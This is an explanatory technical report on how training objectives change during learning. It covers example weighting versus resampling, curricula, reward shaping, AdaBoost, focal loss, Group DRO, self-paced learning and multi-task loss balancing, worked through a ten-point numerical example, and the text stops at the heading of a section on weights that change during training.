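# Training objectives that change during learning: example weighting, curricula and reward shaping

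## What does it mean for a training objective to change?

In machine learning, a training objective is the number that training minimizes or maximizes. A model has adjustable parameters, anywhere from one to many billions, and training changes them step by step until the number has nearly stopped improving. In the textbook case the objective is fixed, so the examples, their equal weights and the formula stay the same throughout training. But developers now often give some examples more weight than others, introduce material in a chosen order, or alter the rewards a system earns while it is still learning. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds versions of the first two practices at every stage of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

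Some of these changes affect the model that training ends with, while others affect only how training gets there. We can tell them apart with a few definitions and some arithmetic on ten data points.

### Loss, gradient steps and uniform training

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer on one example. Uniform training minimises the unweighted average of the losses over all training examples, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Suppose nine data points are at 0 and one is at 10, and the model is a single number θ, used as the prediction for all ten. Under squared loss, a point at x has loss (θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the points, so uniform training ends at θ = 1.

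It gets there by gradient steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, here 2(θ − 1), and each step moves θ downhill by that slope times the learning rate. From θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step reaches 0.2 and the second 0.36, with each step covering a fifth of the remaining distance to θ = 1.

Averaging over millions of examples at every step takes too much computation, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses the average gradient of a few examples drawn at random. This estimate is right on average, but any single draw can be far off. In the ten-point case, nine draws out of ten move θ towards 0 and the other moves it sharply towards 10.

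### The weighted objective

Now let each example have a weight, and let the weight depend on the training step t:

L(θ, t) = w₁(t) · loss₁(θ) + w₂(t) · loss₂(θ) + … + w_N(t) · loss_N(θ)

In uniform training, all the weights are equal and stay equal. Under squared loss, the minimum of L is at the weighted mean of the points. If the tenth point has weight w and the others have weight 1, the minimum is at 10w/(9 + w), which is 1 when w = 1, 2.5 when w = 3 and 5 when w = 9. The data and the formula for the loss on a single point are the same in all three cases.

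If the weight rises from 1 to 9 during training, the minimum moves, and θ takes time to reach the new one. Suppose θ has settled at 1 when the weight jumps to 9. After ten more steps at the same learning rate, with the weights rescaled to sum to one, θ is about 4.57. If training stops too soon after a change, θ ends up at neither the old objective's minimum nor the new one's.

The location of the minimum depends only on the ratios between the weights. Doubling every weight leaves the minimum where it was but doubles the size of every gradient step, just as doubling the learning rate would. Without rescaling, any drift in the total weight therefore changes the speed of training as a side effect.

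A weight of zero removes an example, which is why Wu describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting. Weights applied to whole sources of text, such as code or web pages, are called domain weights.

### Weighting an example or drawing it more often

To make the tenth point count nine times as much as each of the others, a developer can draw all points equally often and multiply their gradients by weights, or draw the tenth point half the time and use no weights. Both methods have the same expected gradient, 2(θ − 5), and so the same target.

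The two methods differ in how noisy their gradients are. At θ = 5, drawing the tenth point half the time produces gradients of +10 and −10 equally often, a variance of 100. Drawing all points equally often and weighting them produces a gradient of about +5.6 nine times in ten and −50 one time in ten, when the heavily weighted tenth point is drawn. The variance is then about 278.

Sudden large updates can ruin a training run. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) built a toy loss with two minima, at −1 and +1. The minimum at +1 is lower because it belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population, but that group supplies only 10% of the data. Resampling and reweighting both restore the correct objective. With a learning rate of 0.5, the run that resampled the groups in their true proportions stayed near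 +1, while the run that used weights started at 1.1 and ended at −1. Their stability formula explains the difference by showing that, near +1, the expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 45% per step under resampling and grows by 30% per step under reweighting.

Experiments in regression, classification and reinforcement learning support that result, but it does not always hold. In the ten-point case at θ = 9, drawing the tenth point half the time still gives a variance of 100, while even draws with weights give 36. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) restates the general rule that variance is lowest when the chance of drawing an example is proportional to the size of its gradient. If the weight counts as part of the gradient, the best rate for drawing the tenth point is half the time at θ = 5 and one time in ten at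 θ = 9, so the better method depends on the current value of θ.

The two devices can also be combined. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) writes the gradient step with a drawing probability and a rescaling factor for each example, both of which can vary over time. Their product determines how much the example counts in the objective. Importance sampling draws some examples more often and shrinks their gradients to match, and Kutsuna proves that the expected gradient then stays the same as under uniform training. In the ten-point case at θ = 1, drawing the tenth point half the time and multiplying its gradient by 1/5 (and the others' by 9/5) cuts the variance from 36 to about 13 and keeps the target at 1. Without the multipliers, the same draws would move the target to 5. Identifying the objective from a training record therefore requires both how often each example was drawn and the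 multipliers.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Everything so far assumes that each example comes with a right answer, but in reinforcement learning a system has to act and receives only a score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setting at length. An agent starts in some state and uses its policy to choose an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to the action taken in that state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

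The objective usually also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If an agent can choose between 1 point now and 2 points ten steps from now, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the later reward worth about 0.70, and the best policy is to take the single point. At 0.99 the later reward is worth about 1.81, and the best policy is to wait.

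For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs, and use its scores as the reward. They typically train it on human judgements.

### Fixed schedules and adaptive rules

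The methods this report covers change the weights of training examples, their order, or the reward. A developer can either write a schedule for these changes before training starts or set an adaptive rule that computes them from the model's state during training.

| What changes | Fixed schedule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The tenth point's weight rises from 1 to 9 over the first 1,000 steps | Each point's weight follows its current error |
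| Order | Training starts with the easiest 40% of examples and adds 5% after each pass through the data | Harder examples enter once the loss on the current ones stops falling |
| Reward | A bonus for partial progress shrinks to zero by a preset step | A penalty on length grows whenever answers run over a limit |

The schedule for order in the table comes from *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020). A curriculum is a rule for the order in which examples or tasks appear, often from easy to hard. The survey divides curricula into predefined and automatic ones, which is close to the distinction in this report but not identical, because it counts a curriculum as automatic if a data-driven method supplies any part of it. A difficulty ranking that another trained model produced in advance would qualify, even though it doesn't respond to the model being trained. This report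 instead follows *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), which distinguishes curricula that are complete before training from those that adapt during it.

Unlike a fixed schedule, an adaptive rule doesn't let anyone write out the objective for step 5,000 in advance, and it can change the objective without anyone having written down a new one. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) studied a popular reinforcement learning technique that stores past experience and, to speed up learning, resamples the items with the largest current error more often. They proved that any loss combined with non-uniform sampling has the same expected gradient as some other loss combined with uniform sampling. For squared loss, sampling in proportion to the absolute error amounts to minimising its cube,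 which gives outliers more influence.

On the ten points, that rule makes θ settle at 2.5 instead of 1. The tenth point's error is then 7.5 and the others' is 2.5, so the tenth point has three times the weight of each of the others, a ratio no developer chose. The original technique includes a correction whose strength rises on a schedule until it cancels this effect completely. If the correction starts at zero, the target moves from 2.5 back to 1 over the course of training. One method can therefore combine a fixed schedule with an adaptive rule. Fujimoto and colleagues also found environments where they could replace the uneven sampling with the equivalent loss without losing performance, which suggests that part of the technique's benefit came from the altered objective.

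### The training objective and the intended goal

Which of 1, 2.5 and 5 is the best answer depends on the intended goal, meaning what the developers want the system to do. The training objective only approximates that goal.

Even in the simplest setting, the training objective differs from the goal. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) states the goal of supervised learning as low expected loss on the cases the model will be used on. This loss cannot be computed because the full distribution of those cases is unknown, so training uses the average loss on the training examples instead. That average is a fair substitute when the training examples come from the same distribution. When they do not, weighting each example by how common it is in use relative to training corrects the mismatch in expectation, although Kimura and Hino report that this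 is numerically unstable in practice.

We can't tell from the ten numbers alone whether the changed objective is better. If half of the cases in use will be 10s, the tenth point should have nine times the weight of each of the others, and the changed objective, with its answer of 5, fits the goal better than the uniform one. If the 10 is a typing error, the weight of 9 increases the damage it does.

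The choice of loss creates another gap. The mean, θ = 1, minimizes squared loss, but none of the ten points has that value. If the developers want a prediction that is exactly right as often as possible, 0 is better because it is right for nine of the ten points. Minimizing absolute error would have given 0, the median.

A curriculum can leave the final objective unchanged. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the original definition, in which the weights favour easy examples at first, never fall, and are all equal by the end, so the last objective is the uniform one. If we train θ on the nine zeros first and add the tenth point later, θ goes to 0, then climbs to 0.89 ten steps after the switch and eventually reaches 1.

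This guarantee covers only the objective, not the finished model. A deep network's loss has many local minima, and the sequence of objectives can determine which one training reaches. Bengio and colleagues trained a small network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before general rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It made fewer errors on the general shapes than a network trained on those alone, which they took as a sign that the two had reached different minima. Calling a method a curriculum also doesn't ensure that the guarantee applies, because Wang and colleagues record looser definitions under which the weights never have to become equal, or the loss function itself changes from stage to stage.

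Changes to the reward carry more risk because, in reinforcement learning, the reward function specifies the task. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) makes the same point, stating that the function's design directly determines which policy the agent learns. For example, a language model might earn 1 point for a correct answer. If the developers add 0.01 points per word to encourage it to show its working, a correct answer in 20 words earns 1.2 points and a wrong one in 300 words earns 3. The best policy under the new reward is to ramble, and more training brings the model closer to it. The developers can withdraw the bonus before training ends, which restores the old objective but does not by itself undo what the model has learned. They can also leave the best policies unchanged by building the bonus from a potential function, which gives every state a number, and rewarding only the differences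 between those numbers.

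## How do adaptive losses decide what counts more?

Giving the tenth point a weight of nine helps if half the cases the model is used on will be 10s, but hurts if the 10 is a typing error. An adaptive loss computes such weights automatically, usually from only the model's current error on each example. Some rules raise the weight of examples the model gets wrong, while others lower it or drop those examples.

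### AdaBoost

Raising weights after mistakes goes back to boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. Freund and Schapire introduced the best-known version, AdaBoost, in 1995, and Schapire (1999), in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*, sets out the procedure. Labels are +1 or −1, and all N examples start with weight 1/N. Each round then has four steps:

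1. Train a weak classifier on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong, and call the sum ε.
3. Compute α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which grows as ε shrinks.
4. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by e^α and of every other example by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to sum to one.

The final classifier is a vote of all the weak ones, each with its own α as its number of votes.

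Suppose there are ten examples and the first weak classifier gets only the tenth wrong. Then ε is 0.1, α is about 1.10 and e^α is 3, so the tenth example's weight triples while the others fall to a third. After rescaling, the tenth has half the total weight and counts nine times as much as each of the others. After every round, the examples just misclassified hold exactly half the weight, so the latest classifier does no better than a coin flip on the new weights and the next one has to be different.

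Now suppose the second classifier gets the tenth example right but misses two others. Those two rise to 0.25 each, and the tenth drops only to about 0.28. It is still the heaviest example because the weights depend on all earlier rounds.

The training error of the final vote falls exponentially fast if every weak classifier keeps a small edge over guessing. If each is right on 60% of the weighted examples, Schapire's bound on the error after 500 rounds is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, which means no mistakes on 10,000 training examples.

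AdaBoost minimises a fixed loss, even though its example weights change every round. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, describe it as descent on the sum of e^(−z) over all examples, where z is an example's label times the total vote so far and is positive when the vote is right. An example's weight is the steepness of e^(−z) at its current z. Fujimoto and colleagues' result on uneven sampling is similar, in that changing the weights on one loss can be equivalent to using a fixed loss of another form.

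### Focal loss

Deep networks rarely use AdaBoost's rounds, but many use a loss that also gives more weight to examples the model finds hard. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find objects in photographs. Their detector checks about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them background. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This loss is small for an easy example but never zero, so the total over so many easy locations can be large.

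Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right answer:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which gives the following numbers for an easy example and a hard one.

| | Easy example (p = 0.9) | Hard example (p = 0.1) | Ratio, hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
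| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 2.303 | 22 |
| Factor (1 − p)² | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Focal loss | 0.00105 | 1.865 | 1,770 |
| Gradient size under cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Gradient size under focal loss | 0.0029 | 1.10 | 380 |

The last two rows show the gradient of each loss with respect to the model's raw score, which matters more for training than the loss itself. If the factor were a fixed weight on each example, the ratio between the gradients would rise from 9 to 9 × 81 = 729. It rises only to about 380 because the factor depends on p, so the gradient also includes the factor's derivative. For the same reason, the hard example has a larger gradient than under cross-entropy (1.10 against 0.9), even though its loss is smaller.

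In an image with 100,000 easy background locations at p = 0.99 and 100 hard ones at p = 0.1, the easy locations make up 81% of the total loss under cross-entropy and about 0.05% under focal loss with γ = 2.

Lin and colleagues tested their detector on a standard set of photographs. With plain cross-entropy, it reached an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 30.2. The best fixed weight for the rare class raised this to 31.1, and focal loss combined with its own class weight raised it to 34.0. With a larger network, they also compared focal loss with hard example mining, which trains only on the highest-loss locations. Focal loss scored 36.0 and the best mining setup scored 32.8, so in this setting keeping the easy examples at a tiny weight worked better than discarding them.

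The exact formula seems to matter little, since a differently shaped loss that also gives easy examples less weight scored within 0.2 points of the original. But the exponent can be too high. At γ = 5, the score fell back to 32.2.

### Group DRO

AdaBoost and focal loss weight each example individually. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, weights groups that the developers define beforehand, and minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one of their datasets by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, with four groups defined by bird type and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well on average by relying on the background alone.

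Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to one. At every step the method updates the weights and then the model:

new q_g = q_g · exp(η · loss_g) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Here η is a step size. The model then takes a gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight.

Take two groups, A and B, with weights of 0.5 each and η = 1.

- In round one, A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 1.2. The multipliers are 1.22 and 3.32, and after rescaling the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The model takes its step, mostly on B.
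- In round two, A's loss has risen to 0.5 and B's has fallen to 0.8. The multipliers are 1.65 and 2.23, and the weights become 0.21 and 0.79.

B's weight rose again in round two, although the gap between the groups' losses had shrunk from 1.0 to 0.3. The exponents add up over rounds, so a group's weight depends on the sum of all its losses so far, much as in AdaBoost. B's weight starts to fall only when B's loss drops below A's.

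An earlier algorithm took the simpler approach of putting all the weight on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For the gradual update, they proved an error bound for convex losses that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve the bound.

If we treat the nine zeros as one group and the 10 as another, Group DRO converges to θ = 5, where both groups have the same loss. A fixed weight of nine on the tenth point gives the same answer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), though finding them means solving the Group DRO problem first. The equivalence can fail for deep networks, whose losses are not convex. Suppose a compromise has a loss of 0.6 on each of two data points, while two extreme solutions each have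 a loss of 0 on a different point and 1 on the other. Each extreme averages 0.5 under equal weights, and one of them averages even less under unequal weights. No fixed weighting therefore picks the compromise, even though its worst loss is 0.6 and theirs is 1.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. How much it helps in practice depends heavily on whether the network can already fit all the training examples (see the next section).

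### Favouring the easy examples

Self-paced learning instead starts with the examples the model already handles well. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) proposed it for models that must infer something the labels leave out, such as where the labelled object is in a picture. Training for these models often gets stuck in a bad local optimum. Kumar and colleagues wanted to present easy examples first, but there is usually no ready measure of easiness, so they used the model's own performance to judge which examples were easy.

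In its simplest form, the method gives each example a weight v_i of 0 or 1 and minimises

v₁ · loss₁(θ) + … + v_N · loss_N(θ) − λ · (v₁ + … + v_N)

over both the weights and the model. Including an example adds its loss and subtracts λ, so the best choice is v_i = 1 exactly when the loss is below λ. Training alternates between choosing the examples and refitting the model, and λ rises until every example is in.

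In the ten-point example, θ starts at 1 and λ at 4. Each zero has a loss of 1 and is included in the fit, while the 10 has a loss of 81 and is excluded. Refitting moves θ to 0, which raises the loss on the 10 to 100. If λ doubles each round, the 10 remains excluded until λ reaches 128, and then θ returns to 1. The final objective weights all ten points equally, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum.

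Kumar and colleagues beat the leading training method for one such model on four tasks, including object localisation and handwritten digit recognition. But the example also shows a weakness, because leaving out the 10 made the model fit it worse, which then became a stronger reason to leave it out. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* identifies a related problem, which is that the method cannot incorporate prior knowledge and is therefore prone to overfitting. The paper proposes combining the learner's own pace with a curriculum from outside.

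Small-loss selection is the version for datasets with wrong labels, and it can exclude high-loss examples throughout training. A developer who thinks 20% of the labels are wrong might train at each step on the 80% of examples with the lowest loss. This works because networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, as Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). A low loss early in training is therefore some evidence that a label is right. *MentorNet* (2017) replaces the hand-written threshold with a second neural network that learns which examples the first should train on. The two networks train jointly, and the learned curriculum helped image classifiers trained on corrupted labels perform better on new data.

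### Why the two rules conflict

An example can have a high loss because it is rare, because it is hard, or because its label is wrong. AdaBoost and focal loss work well for rare or hard examples, while small-loss selection works well for mislabeled ones. Kimura and Hino list discounting well-classified examples and correcting for label noise as separate uses of importance weighting.

Real datasets often have both problems. A set of 1,000 examples might contain 750 that are ordinary, 50 that are rare but correct and 200 that are mislabelled. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight under three rules, assuming the model has the same high loss on all the rare and mislabelled examples.

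| Rule | Ordinary | Rare but correct | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| High-loss examples count nine times | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Drop the 200 highest losses, ties at random | 93.75% | 1.25% | 5% |

Raising the weights triples the share of the rare examples but puts 60% of the weight on wrong labels. Dropping the high-loss examples removes most of the wrong labels but also 40 of the 50 rare examples. In every row, mislabelled examples have four times as much weight as rare ones. No function of the loss alone can change that ratio while the two groups have equal losses. The developers need some other information, or at least a stage of training at which the losses differ.

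Boosting has the longest record of trouble with wrong labels. Schapire reports that the examples AdaBoost weights most heavily often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. He considers this useful because it helps people find them, though it is less useful if nobody checks. Under AdaBoost's loss, a mislabelled example with z = −5 adds e⁵, or about 148, to the total. The same example would add only about 5 under LogitBoost, a variant whose loss grows more slowly. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses this contrast to explain why LogitBoost copes better with noise. The weights differ even more, since the mislabelled example has 148 times the weight of an example on the boundary in AdaBoost and only twice the weight in LogitBoost.

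Long and Servedio showed that a gentler loss does not always protect boosting from label noise. Their theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, under which an example's weight never falls as the model gets it more wrong. For any such loss and any rate of random label errors, they construct a dataset that boosting would learn perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on the noisy ones. Neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the votes prevents this.

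The dataset has four examples, each with two coordinates. The classifier's score is a times the first coordinate plus b times the second. In one version, the examples are at (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25) and, twice, (0.05, −0.05), all with the label +1. Any positive a with b = 0 classifies them all correctly.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the ideal score for an example under AdaBoost's loss is about 1.1. To give the three examples near the origin that score through a alone, a would have to be 22. But each mislabelled copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of e²², more than three billion. So a stays small, and b grows because that quickly raises the score at (0.05, 0.25). The total loss is lowest near a = 1.27 and b = 2.01, which gives the two examples at (0.05, −0.05) a score of about −0.04. Both are therefore misclassified, and they make up half the dataset.

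Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure is caused by linear classifiers, not by the loss or the algorithm. The example supports this, because the failure arises when one number, a, sets the score both at (1, 0) and at the points near the origin. A model free to score each point separately could give them all 1.1. Long and Servedio also note that boosters that build a branching program tolerate this noise. Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid this failure, but the same flexibility lets them memorise the wrong labels.

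One solution in boosting is to let an example's weight rise with its error, then fall as the error grows further. BrownBoost does this with a non-convex loss, so it ends up giving little weight to examples that the weak classifiers keep getting wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support its resistance to noise. The method assumes that the weak classifiers will soon get correctly labeled examples right, which may not hold for the 50 rare examples in the table.

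Group DRO partly avoids the problem by averaging the loss within each group. One mislabelled image among the 56 waterbirds on land counts for only 1/56 of that group's average, so it cannot raise its own weight much. But if a whole group has unreliable labels, its loss will stay high and its weight will keep growing.

For language models, this choice can now be made in a settings file. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training software with a loss-based weighting component that offers several strategies and starts after a warm-up phase. Choosing a strategy involves guessing what a high loss means in that dataset.

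### Learning the weights from clean data

Developers who have a small set of examples with trustworthy labels can use it to test how they weight the noisy examples. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) choose the weights at each step so that training on the noisy examples lowers the loss on the trusted set.

The method first considers a trial step on a batch of training examples with weights v_i and step size s:

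θ′ = θ − s · (v₁ · ∇loss₁(θ) + … + v_n · ∇loss_n(θ))

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A second gradient then measures how the clean loss at θ′ would change if one of the weights went up slightly from zero. By the chain rule, the clean loss falls at the rate

s · ∇loss_clean(θ) · ∇loss_i(θ)

The dot product of the gradient for training example i and the gradient of the clean loss is positive when the two point in similar directions, which means a step on that example also reduces the clean loss. Examples with a positive product get a weight proportional to it, and the rest get zero. The method then rescales the weights, discards the trial step and uses the new weights to take the real one.

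This settles the ten-point example, provided the clean set is correct. At θ = 1, each zero has a gradient of 2 and the 10 has a gradient of −18.

- If the 10 is a typing error, the clean set contains only zeros, and its gradient is 2. The products are 4 for each zero and −36 for the 10. The 10 gets no weight, and θ moves towards 0.
- If half the cases in use will be 10s, half the clean set is 10s and its gradient is −8. The products are −16 for each zero and 144 for the 10. Now the 10 gets all the weight, until θ reaches 5 and the clean gradient vanishes.

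The training data and the losses are identical in the two cases. Only the clean set differs, and it reverses the weights.

Meta-Weight-Net, by Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), uses the same kind of gradient to train a small network that takes an example's loss and returns its weight. The network learned to give higher-loss examples more weight when the data had rare classes and less weight when it had wrong labels, so the method can find which of the two rules suits a dataset. But the weight still depends only on the loss, so the method would fail on the 1,000 imagined examples, as the hand-written rules do. Ren and colleagues' weights depend on the direction of each example's gradient as well as its size, which could separate a rare example from a mislabelled one with the same loss.

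The method requires a clean set and extra computation at every step. Because the clean set helps determine the training objective, it is no longer a neutral check. If it has no images of waterbirds on land, the method does nothing to protect the model's accuracy on them.

### Balancing several losses

Many networks learn several tasks at once, such as estimating the distance to every point in a street scene and naming the objects in it. The objective is a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. The weights must also account for units, since a squared error is 10,000 times larger when distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres.

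Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, let the network learn a noise level σ for each task. For two squared-error losses L₁ and L₂, the objective is

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂

A large σ reduces a task's weight, and the ln σ terms keep training from making every σ infinite. For a given loss L, setting σ² equal to L minimizes the objective. If L₁ is 4 and L₂ is 0.01, the weights 1/(2σ²) become 0.125 and 50. The task with the lower loss gets 400 times the weight, whereas Group DRO would give more weight to the task with the higher loss.

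Substituting those best values into the objective gives ½(ln L₁ + ln L₂), apart from a constant. Reducing either loss by 10% then lowers the objective by the same amount, whatever the loss's size. Switching from metres to centimetres only adds a constant. This is convenient, but it also gives an ever larger weight to a task whose loss is approaching zero.

GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues published in 2018, compares the tasks' rates of progress instead. Suppose one task's loss is at 80% of its starting value and another's is at 40%. The average is 60%, so the tasks' ratios to the average are 1.33 and 0.67. If the tasks' gradients in the shared layers have an average size of 3, the basic version of GradNorm sets target sizes of 4 and 2 and adjusts the task weights to move the gradients toward them. This gives the slower task more influence, and an additional exponent controls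 how much more.

In 2022, two groups questioned whether these methods are necessary. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found in large experiments on language and vision tasks that the methods did no better than properly tuned fixed weights. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, did not tune the weights at all. They added up the task losses and applied standard regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), which matched or beat the specialised methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. Most of the methods they tested combine or edit the tasks' gradients, so their result is weaker evidence about Kendall and colleagues' rule than about the field in general.

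A likely explanation is that changing the weights mostly changes the compromise between the tasks. An adaptive rule may reach a compromise that does better than equal weights on the task someone cares about, but a search over fixed weights would have found it too.

Part of the case for adaptive weights still holds. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that in linear models too small to fit all the tasks at once, fixed weights can miss some of the best compromises, particularly the balanced ones. Sagawa and colleagues made the corresponding point about fixed weights and the worst group.

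The number of training runs needed to search for fixed weights also grows quickly with the number of tasks. Trying five values for each relative weight takes five runs with two tasks and nearly two million with ten. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, computed the best σ directly from the current losses instead of learning it, and added one adjustable setting for how unequal the weights may become. They report results comparable to an exhaustive search over fixed weights with much less computation. If that holds up elsewhere, the practical reason to use an adaptive rule here is to save training runs. With few tasks, a new method still has to beat the plain sum of losses with good regularisation.

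## Does reweighting change what a deep network finally learns?

In the ten-point example, a weight of nine on the tenth point moves the answer from 1 to 5, because a single number cannot equal both 0 and 10. Suppose the model gets a second parameter that it uses only for the tenth point. Training then ends with predictions of 0 for the nine points and 10 for the tenth. The loss is zero, and any positive weights give the same result. A larger weight makes the second parameter reach 10 sooner but doesn't change its final value.

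Many deep networks resemble the two-parameter model. An over-parameterised network has enough parameters to fit every training example, and developers often train image classifiers until they fit them all. If the loss on every example can be close to zero at once, there is no trade-off between examples for the example weights to determine, and rules such as focal loss and Group DRO may change only the path training takes.

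### Weights that wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained an image network on 5,000 pictures of each animal for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, each with nine random starting points, and tracked how many test images the networks labelled as dogs.

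The weights had a large effect on that share early in training, but the differences then shrank, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened with pictures of eight other kinds of object and with random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image, while networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's label came from a majority vote over nine networks. Even so, the choice of weights seems to have mattered no more than the choice of random seed.

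The effect of the weights faded slowly, starting long after the networks had classified every training image correctly. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A developer who stopped at the usual point would probably still see an effect from the weights.

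Two common training techniques preserved part of the effect of weighting: L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, preserved none of it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the batch normalisation result. They found the L2 result awkward because the influence of an example's weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and they knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

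When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks developed a lasting bias towards the other. Weighting the examples to offset the imbalance did not remove this bias.

### Why the effect fades

The usual loss for a two-class problem is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). As with AdaBoost, z is positive when the model is right, and here we can call it the example's margin. For large z the loss is almost exactly e^(−z), and multiplying that by a weight w gives

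w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 100 therefore acts like subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the example's margin. Whether that matters depends on how large the margins are.

Take two data points, one at −1 with the label −1 and one at +1 with the label +1. The model's score is a·x + b, and the point at +1 has a weight of 100. Gradient descent eventually keeps the heavier point's margin about 4.6 above the other's.

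| Average margin | Margin of the heavy point | Margin of the light point | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 2.7 | −0.46 |
| 50 | 52.3 | 47.7 | −0.046 |
| 500 | 502.3 | 497.7 | −0.0046 |

When the margins are near 5, the weight moves the boundary almost halfway from the middle to the lighter point, but when they are near 500, the boundary is practically back in the middle.

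The margins keep growing because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Once both points are on the right side, doubling a and b lowers both losses. But the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so each extra unit of margin multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. At a constant learning rate, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5, and a margin of 500 is unreachable in practice. This helps explain why the example weights can still matter long after a network has reached perfect training accuracy.

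With many data points, those nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss as the parameters grow. Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier then converges to the max-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that weights cannot change this boundary because giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as having three copies of it, and extra copies in the same place do not narrow the gap. Deleting a point can widen the gap, which fits what Byrd and Lipton saw when they discarded examples.

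Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They assume weights between two positive limits, a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and a model that can separate the classes. For linear classifiers, the boundary's direction then converges to the max-margin direction whatever the weights are. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound after a million steps is half the bound after a thousand. The weights affect only the constant in that bound. Extra weight on hard examples near the boundary makes the constant smaller, so it can speed up training without changing the direction the boundary converges to.

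Their result for neural networks is weaker. It requires a network without bias terms and a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters. The smallest margin relative to the size of the parameters then approaches the best possible value, whatever the example weights, but two networks that share that value can still disagree on some inputs.

Xu and colleagues also covered linear models that cannot separate the data. For these models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate, just as they determine the answer in the original ten-point example.

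### Weights that change during training

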